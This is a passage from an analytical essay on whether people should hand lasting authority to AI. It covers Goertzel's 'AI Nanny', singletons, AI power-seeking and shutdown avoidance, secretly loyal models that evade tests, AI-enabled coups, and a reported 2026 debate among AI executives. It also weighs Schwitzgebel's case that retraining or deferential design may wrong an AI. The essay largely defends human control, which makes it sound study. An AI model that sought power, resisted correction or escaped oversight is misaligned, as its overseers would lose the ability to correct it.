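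Oil states offer some evidence about governments that do not depend on their people's work. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil exporters tended to be less democratic, and one explanation he tested was that rulers with oil money need not bargain with taxpayers. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and stayed one. It may therefore matter a great deal whether people secure their rights before their labour loses its value. But an oil state still needs soldiers and clerks, so a fully automated state would be a harder test of those rights than any on record.

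Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the economy and of public decision-making has passed to AI, limiting that share, and strengthening people's influence over institutions. They knew of no credible plan for stopping this shift, and they think that aligning each system with its designer's wishes would not be enough. Their argument is weaker as a forecast, because voters who see their influence shrinking can still vote for redistribution or for limits on automation. As with other fast-moving technologies, voters and institutions may act too slowly, though this danger would probably take years or decades to develop.

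### Whether a deferential AI would be wronged

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is concerned about the AI systems themselves. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), he and Mara Garza imagine a conscious AI whose interests count as much as a person's. Its designers have made it want nothing more than to fly into the sun on a short scientific mission and die there. Although the AI feels no resentment, Schwitzgebel and Garza think its designers have wronged it by making it value its own life too little.

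Schwitzgebel applies the same reasoning to AI safety in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025). A system that always put human interests above its own would lack the self-respect a person ought to have. The objection applies only if some AI systems have moral status, and nobody knows how to test for that. Schwitzgebel and Garza recommend that developers avoid building systems whose status is unclear, which would rule out many of the systems discussed in the rest of this argument.

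The philosopher Steve Petersen defended willing robot servants in *Designing People to Serve* (2012). He argued that a robot that enjoys doing laundry is not a slave, because its designers did not override any earlier wishes. This is harder to accept for an AI designed to want to fly into the sun. A better defense of human control is that it does not require servility. A surgeon can accept that a medical board may suspend her without believing that her life is worth less than her patients'. An AI system can likewise accept correction and shutdown and still object openly, as Anthropic allows Claude to do.

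Shutdown need not be like death, because a developer can store a model and run it again. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve its released models for at least as long as the company exists. Retraining is more troubling, since it can change what the system cares about. If the system has moral status, overseers would need a serious justification for retraining it, much as health officials need one to quarantine people who have done nothing wrong. They might have one while nobody can tell whether the system's aims are safe. But quarantine ends when a test comes back negative, so developers who rely on this justification ought to be working on a way to test whether a system's aims are safe.

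Even if Schwitzgebel is right, it does not follow that AI should govern people, because a person's full moral status does not give her a right to rule her neighbours.

### The AI Nanny and the singleton

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed giving an AI system authority over the whole world for up to 200 years. The system would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and command of a huge number of robots. It would keep dangerous technologies in check while people worked out how to create much more powerful AI safely.

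Goertzel would program the AI Nanny not to change its goals or quickly raise its own intelligence. It would prevent technologies that threatened its work, and help to abolish disease, scarcity and involuntary death. It would avoid anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

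He gives five premises:

1. People cannot practicably halt the advance of technology.
2. Technology lets small groups do more and more damage with fewer resources.
3. People are becoming less able to monitor technology and prevent disasters.
4. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could be trusted to bring about a good long-term future.
5. A permanent or very long ban on new technology would be undesirable.

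The first three points are close to the premises of the argument from slow institutions, but Goertzel uses them to support a system that people could not freely overrule. Deciding whether AI should be controllable therefore requires, in addition to those premises, a judgement about whether people or the AI would make the worse mistakes.

Goertzel acknowledges that nobody could state the Nanny's goals precisely, and that it might misinterpret even its instruction to be open-minded. He is less convincing about power-seeking. Steve Omohundro had argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AI systems would tend to acquire resources and protect their goals, and Goertzel replies that this applies only to systems competing with equals. But Russell's coffee-fetching robot had a reason to avoid being switched off even though it had no rivals. The length of time the Nanny would be in control adds to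 the risk. If it had only a 0.1% chance each year of going irreparably wrong, the chance of it doing so within 200 years would be about 18%.

Goertzel sees two ways the Nanny could be installed. The most powerful governments could cooperate, or one party could act without asking the others, in an "assertion of power". Such an assertion would be an AI-enabled coup. Cooperation would require governments to agree on something far more drastic than the inspections and training limits they have failed to agree on so far, and if they could do that, they might not need a Nanny. Goertzel expects cooperation to become much easier once the world's leaders see the dangers of advancing technology more clearly.

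The AI Nanny would be a singleton, which Bostrom's *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom expects that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. A singleton would end the competition described in step 3 because it would have no rivals, and it could hold back a dangerous technology for as long as it chose. But a bad singleton could also stay in power for as long as it chose, because by definition nobody could remove it.

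### The handover debate of 2026

Goertzel wrote openly in favour of AI rule, whereas AI executives in late 2026 accused one another of quietly accepting it. They were arguing about handover, which means deliberately giving AI systems lasting authority over major social decisions. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports on an October lecture in which Ball argued that the industry had largely accepted that machines would eventually run companies and governments, though he did not think most people in it wanted this. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said.

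The science writer Ruxandra Teslo noticed the same fatalism in some people building AI, according to a newsletter post by Zvi Mowshowitz. They hoped an outside force would stop them because they felt unable to stop by themselves. Teslo told the New York Times that AI was the first technology from Silicon Valley whose stated goal was to reduce human agency.

In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Madison Mills reports that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would hand authority to superintelligent systems, and that in many cases it should. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, so readers cannot check the claim, which concerns some employees' views and not company policy. The article also reports complaints from "top AI executives", a phrase Zvi thinks mostly refers to OpenAI, a competitor. An Anthropic spokesperson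 told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Zvi, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has also publicly rejected handing over authority.

Mills also quotes public remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO. In February he said that people would really want to turn things over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

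Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reproduced. He called the idea that he favoured surrendering free will to AI absurd, and called turning over governance to AI "a terrible idea". Defenders of autocracy, he wrote, have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and that the same applies to rule by AI. By this reasoning, a slow institution still has the right to decide, so its slowness does not justify replacing it with AI.

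Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* calls it "deeply unclear" whether existing social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring. He still wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI, so he has to explain how they can do so in time. His three steps for slowing development are part of that explanation.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had already spoken against handing control to AI. In an interview on 18 November, reported in EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026), he said that he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, considered it a "terrible idea" and that it could happen by accident as well as by design. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". In their public statements, the leaders of rival laboratories agree more than the accusations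 suggest.

### Whether the opponents of handover have a plan

Zvi accuses opponents of handover of having no workable alternative, which he sums up as "The Plan is No Plan". He thinks most AI companies know that handover is a bad solution but have nothing better, and hope that something democratic will emerge. He considers every alternative more hopeless than handover, except not building superintelligence.

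Zvi reports that Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, wants people to keep control by using AI to monitor AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak does not think this will succeed on the present course. It would need a cap on the rate of AI progress, and according to Zvi, Barak knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

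On 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains OpenAI's reasoning that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety measures improved, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

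OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on its measure of text prediction, called perplexity. If a model assigns the words that actually come next probabilities of p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives two successive words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A regulator can use perplexity to compare models, but it is a poor measure of how far they have surpassed people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022) that people already predicted text worse than quite small models, which were obviously not superintelligent. Somebody would still have to decide which perplexity was too low, and OpenAI proposed no way to make its rivals comply.

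The statistician William Fithian, quoted in Common Dreams, agreed with Wang's warning but pointed out that Wang did not promise that Meta would slow down or ask the government to intervene. Fithian proposes immediately halting the training of new frontier models and negotiating with China to make the halt international.

Ball's suggested remedies might concentrate power. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, a critical account of his lecture, describes him as open to restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps to nationalising the industry, and objects that this would amount to a monopoly. The objection may be unfair to Ball, who names the concentration of power as the most serious long-run risk, but a government that keeps AI away from nearly everyone would have the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about.

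Zvi's charge is largely correct, since none of these proposals includes a means of enforcement. His preferred course has the same weakness, because a decision not to build superintelligence is useless if a rival builds it. If people handed control to an AI, they would still have to stop anyone from building a competing system, or count on the AI to do it.

### Delegating a task and ceding authority

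Amodei complains that his critics confuse governing the world with doing a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He is right that these differ. People delegate a task when they choose the goal, can judge the result and can take the job back. They give up authority when the system chooses among goals for them and they can no longer undo this.

Human institutions often delegate decisions without giving up ultimate control. Since 1997 the Bank of England has set British interest rates without asking ministers, but the government sets its inflation target, and Parliament can change the law that gives the bank its independence. An AI system could set interest rates on the same terms, and people would still have ultimate control provided that they kept both the legal power and the skill to replace it.

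Skill is the harder condition to meet. *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing over decisions from handing over trust, and notes that one can happen without the other. A minister who signs every order herself, but relies on AI analysis that nobody in her department can check, still makes the decisions but has handed over trust. Her signature still has legal force, but she has no independent basis for withholding it. Many small delegations of this kind could add up to a loss of authority that nobody chose. Amodei's denial does not address this possibility, since he denies only that he wants people to give up control on purpose.

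His own examples include both doing tasks and choosing goals. A driverless car does a task, but an AI system that decided which human conduct to reward across an economy would be choosing goals, even if it derived them from human values. Perhaps people should also keep some decisions for themselves, however well machines perform. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What will remain for people to do* calls these "moral limits", meaning tasks that may require a human to exercise moral judgement. Sentencing a criminal is a plausible example, since the convict may be owed a judgement by someone who answers to the same laws.

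### For and against a lasting handover

Supporters of handing control to AI argue mainly that it would make better decisions. Mills reports that they compare it to driverless cars. If these crash less often than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same reasoning, refusing to let a better decision-maker take over would cause avoidable deaths. The comparison is persuasive where people agree on what counts as success. Nearly everyone wants fewer crashes, but people disagree about how much a country should spend on pensions, and a more intelligent system cannot settle that disagreement by calculating better.

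Another advantage of an AI government is that it could respond to a new danger within minutes. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems in charge might also be alarmed by the pace of progress and slow it down, perhaps within a couple of weeks. That would help with the danger of technology moving too fast for institutions to respond, but it is a guess about the motives of systems that do not exist.

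An AI ruler might also abuse power less than people do, since it would have no relatives to enrich and no fear of prison after leaving office. But its developers would choose its training, and if they made it secretly loyal to someone, it could commit the same abuses as an ordinary dictator. Tests cannot yet rule out such a loyalty, because models often detect that they are being tested. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that any AI given power be able to reason independently about ethics, because rulers that never revised their principles could lock in the moral errors of the 21st century. However, giving a system more freedom to revise its values would make it harder to know in advance what it would do with its power.

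The columnist Ezra Klein asks whether people should hand control to AI even if all goes well. In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a Bulgarian version of his New York Times essay, he imagines that Americans could press a red button to make China the overwhelmingly dominant power. In return they would get more wealth than ever, new medicines and cheap energy, but they could never take back control. Many would refuse, which suggests that they value governing themselves as well as these benefits. The example probably exaggerates how much they value self-government, because national rivalry would also lead some to refuse.

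The word "lasting" matters most. Suppose a decade of human government is worth 100, and a decade of AI government is worth 150 if the AI has good values and nothing if it has bad ones. Suppose also that if people can revoke the arrangement, they discover bad values and take back control after ten years.

| Arrangement for a century | Value if the AI has good values | Value if it has bad values | Chance of good values needed to beat human government |
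|---|---|---|---|
| Human government | 1,000 | 1,000 | – |
| Permanent handover | 1,500 | 0 | 67% |
| Revocable delegation | 1,500 | 900 | 17% |

The numbers are invented, and an AI with bad values could do far worse than produce nothing, and that would raise the 67%. In this example, revocable delegation offers the same benefit as a permanent handover and needs much less confidence in the AI. But it works only if the AI gives the power back when people ask, so it requires an AI that people can control.

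Supporters of a permanent handover can reply that people might revoke a good arrangement for bad reasons. For instance, a would-be dictator could take control from an AI that was protecting everyone from him. This is the best argument for making the handover permanent, and the danger of AI-enabled coups strengthens it. Requiring several independent institutions to agree before anyone takes control back, as with the five key holders, can address much of this concern.

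The choice of institutions remains open. In 2023, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* proposed that people around the world democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, but OpenAI said it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this. Amodei's appeal to legitimate democratic processes also requires such a mechanism. National parliaments are the obvious candidates, but each represents only its own citizens, and a system built in California could affect people everywhere.
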